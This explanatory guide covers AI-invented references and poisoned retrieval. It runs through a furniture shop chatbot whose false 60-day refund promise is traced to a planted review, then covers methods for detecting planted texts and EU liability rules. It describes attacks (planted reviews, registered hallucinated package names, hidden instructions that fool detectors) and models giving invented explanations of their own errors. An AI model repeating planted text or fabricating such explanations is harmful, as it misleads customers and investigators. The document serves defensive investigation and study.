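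If about 4.5 per cent of recommended packages do not exist and someone registers about 1.1 per cent of those names within six months, roughly one recommendation in 2,000 would lead a programmer to a newly registered package, which may or may not be harmful. This estimate assumes that models suggest the registered names as often as the unregistered ones. The risk would grow as people register more names.

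A coding agent, which writes programs and runs commands with little supervision, could raise or lower the risk. It can search the registry and drop any package name it does not find. But if an attacker has registered the name, the search succeeds, and the agent may install the package before a person sees it. Churilov did not test agents, so the rates in the table do not apply to them.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a second check for coding models that run on a programmer's own computer. Their software looks for the package on PyPI and, if it exists, uses its name and registry details to judge whether it looks suspicious. The models invented packages in 0 to 10 per cent of routine tasks and in 40 to 73 per cent of prompts designed to make them do so. The higher range matters to anyone who lets strangers give a coding agent its instructions, though it does not describe normal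 use.

If the furniture shop's programmer uses such an agent, the simplest protection is to configure the agent's computer to install only packages from an approved list and have a person review each addition. This will slow the programmer down at first, but a shop's website probably needs few new packages. Running the agent on a computer without customer data or passwords limits the harm if a bad package gets through.

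### Invented functions and web addresses

An invented interface function is usually less dangerous than an invented package. A program that calls "export_orders" from a library without that function normally stops with an error, and an outsider cannot add the function without control of the library. A function that exists but does something other than what the programmer expects is worse. For example, "export_orders" might leave out cancelled orders, so the program would run but the shop's sales report would be wrong. The programmer should read the documentation for the installed version and test the function on a few orders with a known result.

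The danger of an invented web address depends on which part the model made up. If the shop's chatbot adds a nonexistent page to the shop's real domain, the customer gets an error message, and no outsider can create that page without access to the website. If the chatbot invents the domain itself, anyone can register it, as the fraudster did with the fake returns site. The shop can prevent this by using ordinary software to remove every link in a reply that is not on a list of the shop's own pages.

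### The four checks

The same four questions work for all these references, although the way to answer them differs.

| Reference | Does it exist? | Is it the item described? | Does it say or do what is claimed? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court decision | Look up its citation number | Compare the names, court and date | Read the passage and the outcome, and check for later reversals | Confirm that a court issued it |
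| Academic paper | Open the paper itself | Compare the title, authors and year | Read the relevant part | Confirm which journal or archive published it |
| Software package | Search the registry | Compare the name with the project's own documentation | Test it on an isolated computer | Check the publisher's account and the package's age |
| Interface function | Search the documentation for the installed version | Check which inputs it takes | Try it on data with a known result | Check who maintains the library |
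| Web address | Look up the domain and the page | Compare it with the organisation's official site | Read the page | Confirm who owns the domain |

Howe's citation of *Washington* passes the first, second and fourth checks because the case exists, the name and number match, and a real court issued the decision. It fails the third because Howe wrote that the court had reversed the sentence increase, when the court had upheld it. Only someone who read the case would have caught the error.

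Other references fail different checks. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania brief that cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc." with a number belonging to another case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Someone who looked up only the number would have found a real decision, but under a different name. A harmful package can pass the first three checks if the attacker copies a useful program and adds hidden code, so the fourth check matters most before installing anything.

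Asking a chatbot whether its reference is real doesn't verify it, because the chatbot can invent the confirmation too. Software connected to a database is much better, at least for the first two questions. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from old legal briefs and had GPT-5 search for them with access to legal databases. GPT-5 found every nonexistent citation and 97 per cent of those with the wrong case name. It also found 84 per cent of the misrepresented cases and 83 per cent of the altered quotations, but only 18 per cent of the wrong page numbers.

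The system's published scores also imply that slightly over half of its warnings were false alarms. The proportion would probably be higher in an ordinary brief, which would contain fewer errors than the test, where about a quarter of the citations had one. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that the system also found more than ten typing errors by the briefs' human authors, so a few of the apparent false alarms were real errors.

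Free Law Project offers a service that compares all the citations in a document with more than 18 million in CourtListener. An unmatched citation may contain a typing error or refer to a decision that CourtListener lacks, so the next step is to search for the parties' names. A lawyer can reasonably use such software to find citations that do not exist, but should still read every case that the argument depends on, because missing a misrepresented case can be far worse than spending the time to read it.

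When a reference fails a check, the writer has to reconsider the sentence it supported. The lawyers in *Couvrette* instead deleted the reference and kept the claim. The claim may still be true, but it needs a real source, and the writer should delete it if nobody can find one.

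## Investigating a false answer and correcting it

When a customer complains that the furniture shop's chatbot promised 60 days to return a sofa, the answer alone doesn't show where the error came from. The model may have invented the figure or taken it from an old page or a planted review. If the shop has kept a record of the original conversation, it can find out which by running the question again under controlled conditions.

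### Saving what the model received

Before changing anything, the shop should save everything the model received and produced. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a suitable log, which holds the list of retrieved passages, the ones that entered the prompt, the full prompt and the answer. It also records where each passage begins and ends, so an investigator can later blank out one passage without changing the rest.

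The shop should also save the customer's earlier messages, the operator's instructions, the settings and the exact version of the model, since a vendor may update a model without changing its name. A customer's screenshot is useful but doesn't include the retrieved passages. Repeating the search later may not recover them either, because someone may have edited or deleted a page.

### Repeating the question with and without passages

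A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so repeating a prompt once proves little. If a chatbot gives a false answer 30 per cent of the time, a single repeat will miss the error 70 per cent of the time. The shop should send the saved prompt 20 times, each in a new conversation. It should then repeat the 20 runs with no passages, and again with each passage removed in turn. With five passages, that makes 140 runs in total.

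Suppose the five passages were the current returns page, the delivery page, a page on sofa care, the mattress page and a customer's review stating that sofas can go back within 60 days. Removing any passage except the review makes little difference. These are the other results, with invented numbers:

| What the model received | False 60-day answers |
|---|---|
| All five passages | 18 of 20 |
| The same passages without the review | 1 of 20 |
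| No passages | 6 of 20 |

The review clearly causes most of the false answers to this prompt. If it had no effect, chance would produce such a large drop less than once in a million tries. But the model also gave the false answer six times without any passages, so it has some tendency to say 60 days by itself. The returns page may reduce that tendency, since the model made only one error when it had the page but not the review. The evidence for this is weak, because chance would produce a gap as large as one against six about 9 per cent of the time.

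Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate. One false answer in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25 per cent, so the shop can't assume that deleting the review will solve the problem.

These results do not establish that anyone planted the review. An honest customer may have misremembered the limit, and last year's returns page could have produced the same numbers. To tell these apart, the shop needs its record of who submitted the text and when. It also needs its approved terms to confirm that 60 days is wrong, because a passage with a correct answer can influence the chatbot just as much.

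Removing passages one at a time can miss the cause if two of them state 60 days. Either one may be enough to produce the false answer, so the answer persists when only one is removed, and both look harmless. If the false answer is common when all the passages are included but rare when none are, the shop should try testing without any of the passages that mention 60 days.

The customer's own words may also cause the false answer. If it appears only after the customer writes "since you allow 60 days on sofas", the chatbot has accepted a false premise. The shop can check this by rerunning the question without that phrase.

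### Why the chatbot's explanation is not evidence

If an employee asks the chatbot in a new conversation why it promised 60 days, it may give a reason even though it usually can't see the old conversation. Google's AI similarly gave an exact number of users in Starbuck's case.

In the original conversation, the model can at least read its earlier answer, but it has no dependable record of the calculations behind it, so its explanation is just more generated text. It might apologise and attribute the error to an outdated page that was never in the collection. If the employee asks whether a review misled it, the model may simply agree. The employee can treat the reply as a lead to check against the log, but should not put it in the report as a finding.

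### Tracing an answer to planted text

An attacker may have planted more texts than the one that reached this prompt. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) was the first study of how to trace them from a user's report of a wrong answer. Its method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge which retrieved texts are planted.

In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that hidden instructions in planted texts could mislead the judging model. Under one attack, RAGForensics missed 79 per cent of the planted texts in one question set and 87 per cent in another.

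Their own method, RAGOrigin, ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and gives the model five texts at a time. It stops once half the batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. For example, if the first two batches reproduce it and the next two don't, the method examines those 20 texts. It scores each text on how closely it matches the question and how likely it makes the wrong answer, then splits the texts into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

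In tests with nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of genuine texts and missed fewer than 1 per cent of planted ones. A version that examined only the five top-ranked texts missed up to 80 per cent of the planted ones, depending on the attack.

These figures apply only when an attack caused the wrong answer, because Zhang and colleagues began each test with successful attacks. The last step always produces a higher-scoring group, so the method could label legitimate text as planted when an outdated page caused the wrong answer. The shop should use it to find more planted texts once it has evidence of an attack, not to decide whether an attack happened.

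Cui and Liu trace the answer to a particular sentence. Their system blanks out passages in the saved prompt, reruns it, and picks the passage whose removal weakens the wrong answer most. It then repeats the process with sentences and phrases inside that passage. In their example, a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One passage correctly says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, while another says that it is the capital. Both contain "Sydney", but blanking out the second weakens the wrong answer more.

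This precision is useful when someone has added one false sentence to an otherwise useful page. The overlap between the text the system marked and the planted text, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. The system often begins by looking for the exact words of the wrong answer, so it may do worse when planted text only implies that answer. Its results also apply only to the saved passages, and a new search could return others.

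### Detecting planted answers by token influence

In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) presented TRACE, a method that looks for planted text before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the chance that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:".

influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken at xᵢ

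Here x is the text as the model represents it in numbers, xᵢ is the part for token i, and y is the opening phrase. The gradient, ∇, measures how much the log of the phrase's probability would change if xᵢ changed slightly. A large gradient means the token has a lot of influence on the phrase's probability.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each of five passages, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. In its balanced setting, it treats a phrase as suspect if the phrase recurs in at least four passages. It then measures influence again, replacing "Yes, the answer is:" with the suspect phrase, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in at least three passages.

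On average across three models and three question sets, TRACE detected 88 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of the clean sets of passages. It also identified at least part of the planted answer in 81 per cent of the attacks, which would give an investigator a good place to start.

The false alarms make it unsuitable for blocking answers automatically. If one in 1,000 of the shop's questions retrieved planted text, 100,000 questions would produce 88 correct alarms and about 13,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first screen. It also can't distinguish passages that agree because they are true from passages that agree because someone planted them. In a small test with 17 sets in which at least three honest passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent.

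TRACE would probably miss the furniture shop's review, because it depends on repetition across passages and the researchers have not validated it on single planted documents. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a shop that rents its model usually lacks. The 140 runs are more useful for this complaint.

### Choosing the right correction

The runs and the records together usually narrow down the cause.

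| Finding | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The answer appears without passages, and no passage supports it | The model invented it | Write an approved answer, or have the chatbot decline |
| The answer disappears when the shop adds the current returns page | The search missed the page | Change how the software splits or ranks pages |
| The right page was there, and no passage states 60 days | The model misread or ignored the page | Quote the policy word for word, or check claims before sending |
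| The answer depends on last year's page | Outdated document | Remove the page, or select it by order date |
| The answer depends on a text from outside the shop | Honest mistake or planted text | Remove it from policy searches and check the account's other texts |
| The answer appears only after a customer's false premise | Leading question | Have the chatbot correct the premise first |

More than one row may apply. The shop should exclude reviews from its searches about returns and keep a copy of this review as evidence. Because the model also produced the 60-day answer when given no passages, the shop should have the chatbot decline to answer questions about returns whenever the current page is missing.

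A filter that blocks the words "60 days" would be quicker, but it would leave the review in place, so the chatbot might tell the next customer "two months" instead. A stronger model may not help either, since a model that follows the retrieved passages more faithfully could repeat the review more often.

### Retesting and watching for a return

The shop should retest the complete chatbot instead of the saved prompt, because the search will return another passage in place of the review. Twenty correct answers in a row is still compatible with an error rate of about 14 per cent, so a few hundred runs are better for a question about refunds. The runs should include different wordings, such as "Can I send my couch back after six weeks?" The shop should also rerun its ordinary test in case the correction has made the chatbot decline questions it used to answer well.

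The shop should then add the failed question to the permanent test and repeat the test whenever it changes a policy page or the vendor updates the model. Software can search new replies for any sofa returns limit other than 30 days. Running the same search on old logs will find other customers who received the false answer, so the shop can write to them before they miss the real deadline. Even a thorough repair may not end a legal dispute. Aesthetify's dispute continued after it corrected its chatbot but refused to sign an undertaking.

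### Who is liable when an outsider planted the answer

The rulings in Moffatt, Hamm, Hangzhou and Munich were not based on planted text. A court considering it would therefore apply general principles, and the result may depend on the type of claim.

If the customer claims negligence, the shop might argue that the person who planted the review caused the loss. In common-law countries, a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing can sometimes free a careless defendant from liability. The argument is much weaker if the wrongdoing was foreseeable and the defendant should have guarded against it. A shop that lets anyone post reviews, and lets its chatbot use them to answer policy questions, can easily foresee a false one. Zou and colleagues had demonstrated the attack by 2024, and keeping reviews out of searches about returns takes little effort.

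The shop would have a better defence if an intruder had got past good security and altered the approved returns page, because reasonable care does not require preventing every attack. The shop would need to prove its precautions, for example with records of who could edit the page and how quickly it noticed the change. In California, AB 316 allows such arguments about foreseeability and comparative fault.

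The defence would help less against a claim that does not require fault. DLA Piper reads the Hamm ruling as holding the clinic's directors responsible for the chatbot's statements regardless of the data used to train or ground it. On that reading, a court could still order an end to a misleading statement that came from a planted document, although the judges in Hamm were not considering an attack.

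The shop might also argue that its chatbot invented nothing and only repeated a document. This argument has some merit for a search company. Google lost in Munich largely because none of the linked pages contained its claims. If an overview accurately repeats a planted page, the claim has a source, and the company harmed by the claim can at least try to sue the page's author.

The argument is weak for the shop because the customer asked about the shop's own terms and received what looked like the shop's answer. Even if the chatbot copied a stranger's review accurately, it still misstated those terms, and the shop chose to let it use reviews for such questions. The position would be different if the chatbot had replied that one reviewer mentioned 60 days but the shop's limit was 30.

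It also matters whether the customer demanding a refund planted the review, because someone who planted it knew the promise was false and could hardly claim to have relied on it. An innocent customer could still make that claim, but after paying them, the shop could try to recover the money from whoever planted the text, if it can identify them.

### What the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers

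*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

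The recitals, or explanatory notes before the articles, in the September 2024 text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) specify that software includes AI systems, even those that customers use over the internet, and that an AI system's developer counts as a manufacturer. Under the articles, a business also counts as a manufacturer if it has a product designed or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. A furniture shop that offers a vendor's chatbot under its own brand might therefore count as a manufacturer.

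Only people, not companies, can claim for their damage, and only for three kinds:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

A false refund promise causes none of these. The sofa customer has lost money, but nobody is hurt and the sofa is intact. The recitals of the European Union directive class such a loss as "pure economic loss", which should not by itself trigger liability under the directive. The customer can still sue under contract or consumer law, which the directive does not change.

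The directive is more relevant to dangerous advice. Suppose someone plants a review stating that a tall wardrobe does not need fixing to the wall. The chatbot repeats this, and the wardrobe falls, breaking a customer's arm and damaging their television. The directive covers this kind of damage, but the chatbot's manufacturer could point to a recital under which information is not a product. The recital gives media files and e-books as examples, so the manufacturer would compare the chatbot's answer to a bad sentence in a book.

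The customer would reply that the defective product is the software that selected the review and presented it as safety advice. Another recital supports this view by keeping a manufacturer liable for harm from a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. The customer seems to have the better argument when software composes an answer to a particular question, but the text does not settle the point.

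### Security defects, attackers and missing logs

Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account, and according to the recitals, a security weakness can make a product defective. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person.

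If a defect and an outsider's act together cause the damage, the outsider's part does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. In the wardrobe case, the manufacturer could not reduce its payment on the grounds that a stranger had planted the review. But the customer would first have to prove that the chatbot was defective, and a successful attack does not automatically prove it. The customer's own fault could reduce the compensation, for instance if they had read the printed warning to fix the wardrobe to the wall and ignored it.

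A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within its control. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence. This would be hard to argue about planted text, because researchers have studied it openly for years.

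The rules on evidence give companies another reason to keep good records. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence it holds, such as the saved prompt and passages. If the company does not, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if EU or national law required the product to be able to log its operation and it could not.
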